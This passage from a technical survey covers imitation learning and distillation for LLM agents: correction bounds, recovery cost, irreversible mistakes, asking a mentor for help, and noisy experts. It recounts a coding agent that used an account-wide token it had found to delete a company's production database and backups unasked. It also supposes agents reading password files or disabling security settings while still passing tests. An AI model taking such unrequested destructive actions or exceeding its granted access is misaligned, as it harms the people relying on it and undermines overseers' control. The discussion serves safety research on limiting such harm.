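Wang and colleagues found that the gap between agent and expert grew turn by turn. Gui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop, Where to Restart*, looked for the same trend in simulated customer service for a shop and found little sign of it. The expert's average score for the agent's text was almost flat over the first dozen turns. When they aligned 267 failed runs by the agent's first wrong action, the scores were steady before that action, dropped at it, and stayed low afterward.

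The proof of the $T^2\epsilon$ bound also divides a run at the first mistake. A drop at that point may also explain part of the trend Wang and colleagues saw, since more runs contain a mistake by turn 20 than by turn 5. The average in the customer-service runs may have stayed flat because the software deleted the agent's earlier reasoning from the prompt, which left the expert less unfamiliar text to read. The drop at the first mistake was only 0.3 standard deviations, so a low score on a single turn would be a poor way to detect a mistake.

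Gui and colleagues used the drop to save computation. They stopped a run once the expert's scores had fallen far enough in total, and started the next attempt from a good point in an earlier one. The agent did as well as with full-length runs and trained 3.7 times as fast. This method discards most of the states that follow a mistake, which DAgger was designed to collect. If losing them does no harm, plain distillation was probably learning little from them.

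*PivotOPD* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found direct evidence of this in ALFWorld. The game includes a program that finds the shortest way to finish from any position, so the researchers could identify each action that moved the agent further from its goal. Of 262 failed runs by three models, 59% contained such a mistake. The first such mistake typically came between turns 8 and 12 of a possible 30, and the models then continued for another 18 to 21 turns without recovering.

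They took the 72 runs in which the smallest model had failed after a mistake of this kind, and replayed them with different kinds of help:

| Help given during the replay | Replays that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| The right action at a random later turn | 17% |
| The right action in place of the mistake | 59% |
| The mistake left in, then the right action on the next two turns | 58% |

This result is the closest these experiments come to measuring the recovery cost, $\mu$. Two turns of expert help after the mistake did as much good as preventing it, so in most of these runs the damage took little expert help to repair, but the agent couldn't repair it by itself. In theory, corrections should help most in this situation.

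Standard distillation didn't teach the agent the repair. It reduced the share of tasks that the agent failed from 79% to 56%, but failures that followed a mistake only fell from 51% of tasks to 49%. The agent learned from the scoring not to repeat the particular wrong action, whose typical probability fell from 0.999 to less than 0.00001. But there were many other wrong actions it could take, and the right action still had a probability below 1% at every one of these mistakes. The expert in this test was a copy of the agent with extra information in its prompt, and a stronger expert might have done better.

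He and colleagues then had a larger model find the likely mistakes and give the right action for each, as well as for the next turn or two. An 8-billion-parameter agent trained this way recovered from mistakes more than three times as often as one trained with standard distillation. On SWE-bench Verified, with an agent from a different family of models, the method raised the score by 3.2 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for standard distillation.

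How much practising recovery helps depends on the task. With a 1.7-billion-parameter agent in ALFWorld, training only on how to avoid mistakes gave a success rate of 72.5%, and adding recovery raised it to just 73.7%. In a simulated online shop, adding recovery raised the agent's best validation score by 21.5 points.

### The price of a correction

Most of these comparisons leave out the cost of the expert's help. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) includes it, and tests three settings other than repository bug fixing: question answering with a search engine, ALFWorld, and command-line tasks. In each setting, the agent first learned from demonstrations. The expert then took over at random turns, either for a few turns or until the end. The paper compares the results with those from spending more on demonstrations.

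| Work | Longest run allowed | Gain over the best agent trained on demonstrations alone (95% interval) | Saving in expert cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions | 5 turns | 0.5 points (0.1 to 0.9) | 20% |
| Command line | 32 turns | 5.4 points (0.4 to 10.4) | 83% |
| ALFWorld | 50 turns | 1.1 points (−1.5 to 3.8) | 5% |

The theory would predict the small gain on five-turn searches, since errors have little time to compound. The unclear result on ALFWorld is harder to explain by the length of the runs. On the command line, the corrected agent needed 1,520 demonstrations and 760 short corrections, while the researchers tried up to 15,209 demonstrations without corrections.

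The length of each correction also mattered. In DAgger, the expert gives one action per state. On the command-line task, three expert turns in a row led to a score 7.8 points higher than one turn did, and raised the total expert cost by only 11%. Most of the cost of a short correction comes from reading the history, so a second and third turn add little. Letting the expert continue to the end cost more and gave no clear improvement on that task.

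On unfamiliar ALFWorld rooms, an agent with half a billion parameters reached 77.2% with three-turn corrections and at most 72.9% with distillation, which used about 15 times as much computing time. Agents this small are also the most likely to suffer from a cold start.

### From model experts to human overseers

The agents in these comparisons have between half a billion and 32 billion parameters, and even the best is much weaker than today's frontier models. Developers do use distillation on much larger systems. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), NVIDIA's flagship Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from more than ten specialised experts that scored its own runs. This is evidence that the method is practical at scale, but it doesn't show how much more a frontier agent would gain from corrections than from demonstrations. The difference could be smaller if stronger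 agents already recover from most of their mistakes.

Human overseers also couldn't provide this much help. Li and colleagues asked their expert for an action at every turn of 2,560 runs. At 40 turns per run, that is about 100,000 labels, which would take a developer roughly 1,700 hours at a minute each. The short corrections in *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* are more realistic, since 760 of them would take about 127 hours at ten minutes each. None of these studies tested whether a person's corrections would be as consistent as a model's, or as useful to the agent.

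The larger gap is that these studies judge success by automatic checks, such as whether a patch passes the tests in the coding studies. The looping runs that did so much damage in the experiment by Lauffer and colleagues pass these checks. An agent that fixed the bug but also read a file of passwords or switched off a security setting along the way would pass too.

An overseer concerned with safety cares most about actions like these, which may be very rare. If an agent does something harmful in one run out of 1,000, a 500-task evaluation has about a 39% chance of including at least one example, and the score wouldn't change if it did. The experiments support using corrections to make agents more capable, but they don't show whether the same training would make rare, harmful actions less common.

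## Mistakes that cannot be undone

A mistake that nobody can reverse can matter more than all the agent's other mistakes together, even if it happens only once in 1,000 runs. DAgger's bound on extra cost over $T$ steps is $\mu T\epsilon$. The error rate $\epsilon$ counts every mistake equally, so only the recovery cost $\mu$ reflects how serious a mistake is.

### From a bad edit to a deleted database

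An action's cost-to-go is the total cost of the rest of the run if the expert takes over after that action. Recovery cost is the difference in cost-to-go between the worst action in any state and the expert's own choice there.

For a wrong edit that the expert can revert with version control, the difference is 2, as in the running example. If the agent instead deletes the production database at step 10 and no copy exists, the expert can do nothing useful, and each of the 41 steps from step 10 onwards has a cost of 1. The same deletion at step 1 would have a total cost of 50. Since $\mu$ is a maximum, this one action sets $\mu = 50$ for the whole task, and the bound becomes 50 × 50 × 0.01 = 25.

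That equals the original upper bound for behaviour cloning, so corrections no longer give a better bound. After the deletion, the expert cannot demonstrate a recovery. The useful label is for the state just before the deletion, and recordings of the expert may already include that label.

The maximum includes actions that the agent never takes. If the agent has a password that lets it delete the database, $\mu$ is 50 even if the agent has never tried to delete it.

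The theory can also understate a disaster because it caps the cost of each step at 1, so a lost database counts as at most 50 wasted steps. A team that would rather waste a million steps than lose its database would have to assign each wasted step a cost of 0.00005. Ordinary slips would then add almost nothing to the total cost, while $\mu$ would stay at 50.

How recoverable a mistake is also depends on who the expert is. In April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, a single call to the cloud provider, Railway, also removed the volume-level backups, and the outage lasted 30 hours. PocketOS first heard that the data was unrecoverable. Railway then restored it, apparently in full, according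 to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

Abdelwahab gives Railway's own account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. A deletion through the API took effect at once, but a customer who deleted the same data through the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. How easily the customer could recover the data therefore depended on the route. The loss looked total to the customer, but Railway's staff were able to reverse it.

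### Why a maximum can be too pessimistic

The proof of the $\mu T\epsilon$ bound adds up the actual harm from each mistake in the states the agent reaches, and only in its last step replaces each of these harms with $\mu$, the largest possible one. If few of the agent's mistakes are disastrous, the bound is far too high.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a rough idea of how rare irreversible mistakes might be. Claude classified nearly a million tool calls made through Anthropic's public API and judged 0.8% of them to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Suppose the same share of the coding agent's mistakes are irreversible, so that 0.8% cost 50 and the rest cost 2. The average mistake costs about 2.4. With half a mistake per run, the expected extra cost is about 1.2, instead of the 25 it would be if every mistake cost 50.

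But an average can make a serious risk look small. On the same figures, about one run in 250 contains an irreversible mistake, so a team with 1,000 runs would have about four such mistakes every day if it did that many runs daily. Mistakes may also be irreversible more often than ordinary actions are. For example, the PocketOS agent made a deletion that nobody had asked for.

Other measures depend on what the agent can do after a mistake. *Recoverability Has a Law* (2026) uses expected recovery regret, the gap between an agent's expected loss and that of the best recovery policy facing the same faults, such as malformed tool outputs. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) scores each state by how well the agent's next few steps from it would match the expert's. It then directs exploration towards uncertain actions that lead to high-scoring states.

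By contrast, $\mu$ is defined on the assumption that the expert takes over. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) leaves open whether the expert's ability to recover is the right measure when the agent can't match her. In He and colleagues' replays, a little expert help rescued most failed runs, but the agent rarely recovered by itself. A low $\mu$ therefore gives little assurance that such an agent will recover from its mistakes when unsupervised.

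### Making more mistakes reversible

A team can lower $\mu$ without retraining the agent, because $\mu$ depends partly on the environment and the tools. The table shows the effect of a backup in the running example, assuming it takes five steps to restore the data and redo any lost work.

| Worst action available to the agent | What the expert can do next | μ | Bound, μTε |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong edit under version control | Revert it in one step | 2 | 1 |
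| Deleting the database, with a usable backup | Restore it in about five steps | 6 | 3 |
| Deleting the database, with no backup | Nothing | 50 | 25 |

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) lists three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly from a backup. Someone must have saved the full earlier state, whoever is responsible for recovery must already have permission to write it back, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. If an agent emails customer records to a stranger, the third condition fails and a backup cannot undo the mistake.

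Their experiments show that even simple repairs can fail. Restoring the saved copy of a file also erased edits that someone else had made after the agent's mistake. The documented way of undoing a Git commit didn't fully restore a merge that had been in progress. A developer who assumes that version control makes every edit easy to reverse may therefore underestimate $\mu$.

It is also hard to agree on which actions are reversible. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 agent tools into five classes. Sufi then rated 148 of them with an AI assistant's help. Only 75 ratings matched the original class, and 67 were in a less reversible one. One reviewer can't establish which ratings are right, but the disagreement is a reason to test a recovery before relying on it.

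For language-model agents, *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the conversation from the outside world. A developer can always cut recent turns from the conversation, but whether she can reverse a change in the world depends on the action that caused it. Some systems prepare for this. *POLAR* (2026) describes one, SagaLLM, that writes a compensating action for each step as it plans, then runs those actions in reverse order if something fails.

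Restricting permissions lowers $\mu$ by taking the worst actions away from the agent. The PocketOS agent had found an access token for the whole account, although Railway offered tokens limited to a single project. Railway also lets customers stage changes, so nothing takes effect until someone has reviewed them. The agent can then only propose a deletion, and a rejected proposal wastes a step or two. After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API.

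A sandbox, which is an isolated copy of the working environment, is most useful during training. DAgger requires the agent to make mistakes somewhere, and in a sandbox it can delete a copy of the database and start again. But the resulting guarantee applies only to performance in the sandbox. If deletion does little harm there because the sandbox can be reset, nothing in training teaches the agent that deletion does serious harm in production.

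### Weighting mistakes by their consequences

DAgger has this problem even without a sandbox, because its labels don't record how bad each action is. Ross and Bagnell illustrate this with a car on a road beside a cliff. Once the car goes over the edge, the expert steers straight ahead, which is easy to imitate. A learner that minimises disagreement with the expert might therefore learn to drive off the cliff immediately.

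The coding agent can fail in the same way. Suppose the expert's label at every step after a deletion is "stop and report the problem". An agent that deletes the database at step 1 and then follows this advice disagrees with the expert on 1 of 50 steps, or 2%. Another agent makes three harmless edits, each with a penalty of 2, and disagrees on 6% of steps. Counting disagreements favours the first agent, even though its total penalty is 50 and the second agent's is 6.

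Ross and Bagnell's remedy is AggreVaTe, short for "aggregate values to imitate". Each training example comes from one run:

- The current agent works up to a randomly chosen step. In the first round, the expert does this part.
- At that step, the agent tries an exploratory action, which may be random.
- The expert finishes the run, and the developer records its cost from the exploratory action onwards.
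- The state, the action and the cost go into a dataset with all the earlier examples.

After each round, the developer trains a new agent to choose actions with a low cost-to-go on the whole dataset. An agent that has seen how much a deletion costs can learn to avoid it at the price of several small slips. With enough data and rounds, the guarantee approaches

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T\epsilon_{\text{class}},$$

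where $\epsilon_{\text{class}}$ is the average amount by which the best policy in the agent's class exceeds the lowest available cost-to-go. The factor $\mu$ has gone because the error is already in units of cost. Suppose that policy makes a slip costing 2 on 1% of steps and a deletion costing 50 on one step in 100,000. The slips contribute 1 to the bound and the deletions 0.025, whereas $\mu T\epsilon$ would be about 25.

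This takes far more work from the expert than DAgger does. She has to finish a run after an odd action she didn't choose, which takes about 25 steps on average and yields one training example covering only that action. A version in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requires her cost-to-go for every possible action in the sampled state. If the agent explores at random instead, one of Ross and Bagnell's finite-data bounds grows with the square root of the number of actions. With 100 possible commands, the bound grows by a factor of 10, but a language model can write an astronomical number of different commands.

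Exploration can also cause the disaster that the agent is supposed to learn to avoid. To learn by trial how much harm a deletion does, the agent has to delete the database, so it needs a sandbox where someone assigns realistic values to the harm. Otherwise the expert has to estimate the harm without finishing the run. Ross and Bagnell suggest that even a crude estimate may improve the agent. A developer could provide one by marking each mistake as trivial, serious or permanent.

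The expert's cost-to-go can also be too optimistic. Suppose an agent can take a short, narrow road between cliffs or a longer, safe route. The expert drives the narrow road without trouble, so AggreVaTe directs the agent there, even if the agent would eventually fall off under every policy it could learn. A coding agent might similarly learn to change a live database directly because a skilled developer could do so safely. An older algorithm, SEARN, avoids this problem by measuring what happens when the current agent finishes the run itself. Ross and Bagnell consider this impractical for imitation learning, and it would mean letting a poor agent continue after its own mistakes.

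### Asking before acting

AggreVaTe's guarantee, like DAgger's, does not limit the damage the agent does while learning. An agent that learns on the job has no separate training period, so even its first fatal mistake does real damage.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study this problem. They define a catastrophe as any harm that nobody can repair. At each step $t$, the agent sees an input $x_t$ and either acts or asks an expert, whom they call the mentor. Let $p_t(x_t,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ avoids catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. The agent's chance of surviving all $T$ steps is the product of these probabilities. Its regret is

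$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t(x_t,a_t),$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy and $a_t$ is the action taken. Here $T$ covers the agent's whole working life, with no resets.

The chance of avoiding disaster over a whole run is the product of the chances at each step, so small risks compound. An agent that is 99.99% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding disaster for 10,000 steps. Ordinary no-regret learning instead adds up losses and lets the total grow as long as the average falls, so 100 disasters in 10,000 steps would count as an average loss of 0.01. Plaut and colleagues require both the expected total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to go to zero as $T$ grows.

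The mentor doesn't have to be optimal, because the agent only has to be nearly as safe as she is. If she would cause a catastrophe in 5% of such working lives, the guarantee allows the agent roughly the same rate. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers.

In general, no agent can meet both requirements. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the query rate goes to zero, worst-case regret goes to 1, which means that in the worst case the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though the mentor never would.

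The construction divides the possible inputs into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other slightly risky, and an answer about one section gives no information about the rest. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 queries. The agent has answers for at most a tenth of the sections and must guess in the others, so it picks the risky action about 450,000 times. Each risky action has on average only a 1 in 40,000 chance of being fatal, but with so many of them the agent's chance of surviving is about 1 in 77,000.

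The positive result also requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is learnable in the ordinary sense. Here that means either that the class has finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes an adversary can force on a good learner, or that it has finite VC dimension and the inputs aren't too concentrated. VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

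The other condition is local generalization. If the mentor's action was safe for one input, it must be nearly as safe for a similar one:

$$\big|p_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - p_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert.$$

Here $\lVert x-x'\rVert$ is the distance between the inputs, and $L$ limits how fast the danger can grow with that distance.

The algorithm uses a standard method called Hedge to keep a weight for each candidate policy and usually picks a policy at random in proportion to the weights. On a small, random share of steps, it queries the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy whose action differs from hers. On the other steps, it searches for a similar input where she chose the action it is about to take. If it finds one, it takes that action. If not, it queries her and takes the action she chooses.

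Hedge limits how often the agent's action differs from the mentor's, and the similarity check limits the danger each time it does, because the mentor has already chosen the agent's action in a similar situation. If the nearest such situation is at distance $r$, acting differently from the mentor lowers the chance of survival at that step by at most $Lr$. As the horizon grows, the algorithm uses a smaller distance threshold, and the total added risk goes to zero.

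### When actions change what comes next

The 2024 guarantee covers only survival, and it compares the agent with the mentor on the same inputs. An agent could satisfy it while doing nothing useful, or while taking actions that lead to situations the mentor would have avoided. Plaut and colleagues left open whether an agent could also earn high reward when some actions are irreversible and it gets only one attempt.

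*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent can learn safely by asking for help, even when some mistakes can't be undone. It illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without help, the agent can only find out which is which by trying one, and it can't undo that choice.

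Comparing the agent with the mentor on the agent's own states would miss this failure. All actions in Hell are equally bad, so an agent there does as well as any mentor would in its place. The car at the bottom of the cliff would also score well, because it still agrees with its expert. The 2025 paper therefore compares separate runs from the same start, so an agent in Hell does worse than a mentor in Heaven at every later step.

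The proof has three parts. The first turns a learner that is told the right answer at every step into one that is told only when it asks. The second adds the similarity check, which makes the learner safe. The third shows that the same algorithm also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. Each departure from the mentor's behaviour shifts the agent's later states only slightly, and together these shifts reduce total reward by at most about $T$ times the bound on added risk. Since that bound goes to zero, the average shortfall in reward per step does too.

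The number of queries over $T$ steps grows roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Ignoring constants, an agent working for a million steps asks for help on about 3% of them if $n = 1$, 53% if $n = 10$ and 93% if $n = 100$. With 10 dimensions, getting the rate down to 1% would take $10^{44}$ steps. The result shows that an agent can learn safely with less and less help, but the formula doesn't predict how many people would be needed to answer its queries. Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with recorded data could greatly reduce the number of queries, because the agent would no longer have to learn everything by asking.

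### What the guarantee depends on

The agent must be able to recognise an unfamiliar situation, and similar situations must have similar safe actions, an assumption called local generalization. Without this assumption, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even if the mentor's policy comes from a learnable class. Plaut and colleagues argue that a good description of the situation can make the assumption reasonable. For example, if the risk of cancer jumps once a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 mm, the description should treat spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm as quite different.

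This condition is hard for a coding agent to meet. Two deletion commands may differ only in an identifier, where one refers to a test database and the other to the live one. If the agent judges similarity by the text, the mentor's approval of the first command seems to cover the second. A better description would include which system each identifier belongs to, but Abdelwahab notes that agents often lack this knowledge or have it wrong. The algorithm also assumes that similarity is measured perfectly, but detecting unfamiliar inputs reliably is still an open problem.

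The mentor must also answer before the agent acts. DAgger can use a label that arrives the next day, because the label improves a later version of the agent. But an answer that arrives after the agent has deleted a database cannot prevent the loss. In the theory, the agent and its environment pause until the mentor answers, but in practice the agent may have to work faster than she can reply.

If no mentor is available, the agent can sometimes decline to act. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) studies an agent that abstains when an input looks too unfamiliar, and proves that its average regret goes to zero when inputs come independently from a fixed distribution. This approach works only if abstaining is safe. A coding agent can usually leave a bug unfixed, but stopping halfway through moving a live database may do as much harm as a wrong command.

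## When the expert is wrong

DAgger's guarantee compares the agent only with its expert, so an agent that perfectly copies a mediocre developer has no excess loss. To judge whether the agent does the job well, we must compare it with a policy that makes no mistakes, and then both the expert's errors and the agent's count.

### Adding the expert's errors to the agent's

Let $\pi^\circ$ be an ideal policy, which takes the best action in every state given the information the agent has. Nobody has such a policy to use as the expert, but it can still serve as a standard.

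DAgger's bound came from replacing the expert with the agent one step at a time. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning*, prove it with the general formula behind that argument, the performance difference lemma. The lemma holds for any two policies, so the ideal policy can take the expert's place:

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^\circ) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi^t}\big[Q^{\pi^\circ}(s,\pi) - Q^{\pi^\circ}(s,\pi^\circ)\big].$$

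The difference in brackets is zero when the agent takes the ideal action and otherwise at most $\mu$, the recovery cost when the ideal policy takes over. The sum is therefore at most $\mu T$ times the share of steps on which the agent doesn't take the ideal action.

Suppose the agent departs from the expert on a fraction $\epsilon$ of its steps, and the expert would depart from the ideal on a fraction $\delta$ of those same steps. Whenever the agent departs from the ideal, at least one of these two things must have happened. The share is then at most $\epsilon + \delta$, so

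$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^\circ) + \mu T(\epsilon + \delta).$$

In the running example, with $\epsilon = 0.01$, $\mu = 2$ and $T = 50$, the bound is 1 if the expert is perfect and 6 if the expert is wrong on 5% of the agent's states. Better imitation can lower the bound by at most 1, while halving the expert's error rate would lower it by 2.5.

The sum is the worst case, in which the two kinds of error never overlap. The agent's true rate of departure from the ideal can be anywhere from $|\epsilon - \delta|$ to $\epsilon + \delta$, which is 4% to 6% here. If $\epsilon$ were also 5%, the range would be 0 to 10%, because the agent might differ from the expert exactly where she is wrong. Where the true rate falls within the range depends on what kind of mistakes the expert makes.

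### Mistakes that average out

Some mistakes are slips, such as a typo or a moment's inattention, which the expert probably wouldn't repeat on seeing the same state again. Suppose three developers label each state, each is wrong 5% of the time, and their slips are independent. The majority label is then wrong at most 0.7% of the time, which lowers the bound from 6 to about 1.7. An agent that trains on many similar states can get much the same benefit from a single expert, because the right label is the most common one across those states.

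Sriraman and colleagues, who attribute the success of on-policy distillation to noise in the teacher, model slips like this:

$$\pi^*_\eta(a\mid s) = (1-\eta)\,\pi^*(a\mid s) + \eta\,\nu(a\mid s).$$

At every step, the expert takes her intended action with probability $1-\eta$ and otherwise samples one from a noise distribution $\nu$. The agent sees only the resulting actions, but its goal is to imitate the expert's intended policy, $\pi^*$.

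An expert's slips do far more damage in demonstrations than in corrections. When the expert slips during a demonstration, the wrong action is carried out, and the rest of the recording may cover states that an expert who made no slips would never reach. If the expert has a 20% chance of slipping at each step, only about one recording in 56,000 reaches step 50 without a slip. If the agent can learn the right action at step 50 only from such recordings, the expert has to make a great many recordings to produce enough of them. When the expert labels the agent's run instead, a slip adds one wrong label to the dataset but doesn't change the run. The agent can learn step 1 from many labels, get through it correctly, and then collect labels for step 2 in the right state.

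In the worst case, no training method can avoid the exponential growth in demonstrations mentioned earlier. With corrections, the number of runs needed by Sriraman and colleagues' algorithm NAIL grows at most with $T^2$. If the clean expert is deterministic and her slips are spread thinly over many wrong actions, the bound for a variant of NAIL doesn't depend on the horizon. The table shows how many times more data each approach needs than it would with a clean expert, ignoring constant factors.

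| Slip rate | Demonstrations, T = 50 | Demonstrations, T = 100 | Corrections, any T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.7 | 2.8 | 1.02 |
| 5% | 14 | 190 | 1.1 |
| 20% | 110,000 | 8 billion | 1.6 |

A careful expert can therefore still teach a short task by demonstration. The result is also compatible with Foster and colleagues' finding that demonstrations are enough when the agent can represent the expert's policy, because their agent only has to do as well as the expert who made the recordings, slips included.

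In an experiment, small models learned to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out the intermediate sums. The expert had a 20% chance of going wrong at each token, and after its first error it wrote only noise. Models trained on demonstrations or with standard on-policy distillation learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions with the expert. Models trained with a practical version of NAIL reached perfect accuracy. The main difference from standard distillation was that the model always wrote its most probable token while collecting feedback, instead of sampling one, so it added less noise of its own.

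Sriraman and colleagues also tried school mathematics problems, with a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model as the teacher. They raised its temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random, until its accuracy fell from 60% to zero. One version of NAIL still taught a smaller model to solve some of the problems. This was possible because a higher temperature doesn't change which token the teacher ranks as most likely. The teacher failed when it had to sample a whole solution, but its ranking of the options at each token was intact. When people make mistakes, the wrong option is often the one they rank first.

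### How sure the expert has to be

*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) describes a noisy expert by her margin in each state, which is the probability of her most likely label minus that of the next most likely. If she would choose one fix 75% of the time and another 25%, the margin is 0.5. At 55% and 45%, the margin is 0.1, and the part of the paper's bound that comes from learning her preferences is 25 times as large. The agent tries to learn a policy that always takes the action she is most likely to choose.

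They prove that learning from demonstrations alone can take a number of runs proportional to $2^T$, where $T$ is the number of steps in a run, even if the expert's most likely action always leads the next by more than 25 percentage points. For 50 steps, $2^T$ is about $10^{15}$. AggreVaTe, in which the expert finishes the run after an exploratory action, fails on the same construction because the expert's mistakes while finishing the run affect the cost that the developer records.

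Sekhari and colleagues' interactive algorithm requests labels only when its prediction is uncertain. It needs the expert to prefer one action by a clear margin, but only in the states that the expert's favourite actions lead to. An ordinary analysis of DAgger would require that margin in every state the agent visits. Sekhari and colleagues consider this unrealistic, since a human driver may be confident in familiar traffic and unsure in an emergency.

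Under the weaker assumption, the bound counts each unclear step on the expert's own path as if it could spoil the whole run. In the running example, if 1% of those steps are unclear, they add about 50 × 50 × 0.01 = 25 to the bound, which makes it no better than the original bound for behaviour cloning. The favourite action may also be wrong. Sekhari and colleagues point out that their target policy reflects the expert's model of the task and needn't be the best policy for it.

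### Mistakes the expert repeats

Suppose a developer always tells the agent to skip a certain test when it fails, because she believes the test is unreliable, but the test is catching a real bug. She will give the same wrong label tomorrow, and so will every colleague who learned the belief from her. If three reviewers share the belief, their majority vote will be wrong as often as each of them is alone.

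More training makes this worse in one respect. An agent that has seen a few of her labels may skip the test sometimes, but one that has seen thousands skips it every time. The disagreement rate $\epsilon$ falls to zero, so the agent looks better by DAgger's measure, but $\delta$ does not change.

Sriraman and colleagues' conditions show where the boundary lies. When nobody knows the slip rate or the noise distribution, the labels may not contain enough information to identify the clean expert. The variant of NAIL for unknown noise assumes a deterministic expert, a slip rate of at most $\alpha$, and noise that gives no single action a probability above $\rho$. It then requires

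$$\alpha(1+\rho) < 1.$$

The right label has a probability of at least $1-\alpha$ and each wrong label gets at most $\alpha\rho$ from the noise, so the condition ensures that the right label is the most common. An expert who slips 60% of the time can satisfy it if her slips are spread evenly over 100 actions, because the right label then appears at least 40% of the time and each wrong one about 0.6%. If all her slips are the same wrong action, she has to be right more than half the time. In the unreliable test example she is never right, and her labels look the same as those of a clean expert who has good reason to skip the test.

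Finding such a mistake requires information from a source other than the expert. In the experiment by Lauffer and colleagues, that source was the tests, because runs in which the expert gave bad advice were more likely to fail them and be excluded from the data. But tests catch only the mistakes they were written to catch, and here the expert's mistake is about a test.

Several experts can also help if they have different blind spots. Sekhari and colleagues extend their method to a group of experts, such as one driver who knows motorways, another who knows cities and a third who knows rough ground. The agent learns to match a combination of their choices, such as the majority choice among those who are confident in the current state, which can do better than any single expert. The developers have to choose the combining rule in advance. A rule based on confidence works when people know the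 limits of their knowledge, but it gives someone who is confidently wrong as much weight as someone who is confidently right.

### States the expert has never handled

An expert's error rate also depends on the situation she is judging. A developer working alone seldom finds a repository with four half-finished fixes, each written to repair the one before. An agent may produce one every day, and in interactive imitation learning the developer has to say what to do next.

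Suppose the expert is wrong on 1% of ordinary states and 10% of states that follow one of the agent's mistakes. If the agent spends 40% of its steps in states that follow its mistakes, $\delta$ is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10% = 4.6%, and the bound is 5.6. A team that measured the expert's error rate on her own work would have used 1% and got a bound of 2.

We can still use the error rate from her own work if we compare the agent with her, and then her with the ideal developer. The agent's total cost is at most $\mu_E T\epsilon$ higher than hers, and hers is at most $\mu T\delta_E$ higher than the ideal, where $\delta_E$ is her error rate in the states she reaches by herself. But $\mu_E is the cost of a mistake when she is the one who takes over, so her inexperience with strange states now raises the recovery cost instead of the error rate. If she typically needs 20 steps to clear up a mess that an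 ideal developer would clear up in two, the combined bound is 20 × 50 × 0.01 + 2 × 50 × 0.01 = 11.

Researchers have begun to measure this in language models. *Less is More* (2026) defines a teacher's recoverability gap as its accuracy when it starts a problem from scratch, minus its accuracy when it continues from the first part of a student's answer. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) finds that the teacher's accuracy falls markedly when it takes over later in a student's incorrect answer. This fall has two possible causes. The teacher may be worse at continuing text it would never have written, which is an increase in $\delta$, or the student may have left a position that is hard for anyone to recover from, which is part of $\mu$.

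Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, took 500 mathematics questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer from a 1.7-billion-parameter student, and checked whether the teacher's scores on the final answer raised or lowered its probability. Scores from a 4-billion-parameter teacher moved the probability in the wrong direction 30.6% of the time. The rate was 34.7% for a 30-billion-parameter teacher and 50.6% for a 235-billion-parameter one, though the larger models are presumably better at mathematics. The largest teacher lowered the probability of 97.8% of the correct answers and 96.6% of the incorrect ones. Ding and Zhang attribute this to the growing difference between student and teacher.

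These rates probably overstate how bad the advice was. A score is negative whenever the teacher gives a token a lower probability than the student does, so the teacher is counted as wrong if it gives a correct answer a probability of 0.95 and the student gives it 0.99. Still, if a teacher marks down right and wrong answers alike, its scores provide almost no information about which answers are right. A more capable expert can therefore be a worse judge of a weak agent's work.

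Training on the agent's own histories makes the teacher's feedback relevant to the agent, but it also asks the teacher about histories where its advice may be unreliable. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) call this the prefix trap in *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay*. They bound the resulting error in the training objective by two terms, one for the mismatch between the training histories and the agent's own, and one for the teacher's unreliability on the training histories. Training on histories closer to the agent's own reduces the mismatch but may increase the teacher's unreliability.

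To stay close to the teacher, the method replays the opening of a run the teacher recorded, lets the student choose the next action, and has the teacher score that action. It gives less weight to later steps, where the two models would have drifted further apart. On mathematics problems with a large gap between teacher and student, the method did better than ordinary on-policy distillation. On search tasks, where the teacher stayed reliable, the two performed about equally. The method was also at least four times as fast per run, because the student never had to use the tools during training.

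Like Gui and colleagues' shortened runs, this leaves out the states that follow the student's own mistakes. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* makes a similar compromise by training on all of a successful answer but only on the opening of a failed one. These compromises make sense only if the teacher's advice after a mistake is poor.

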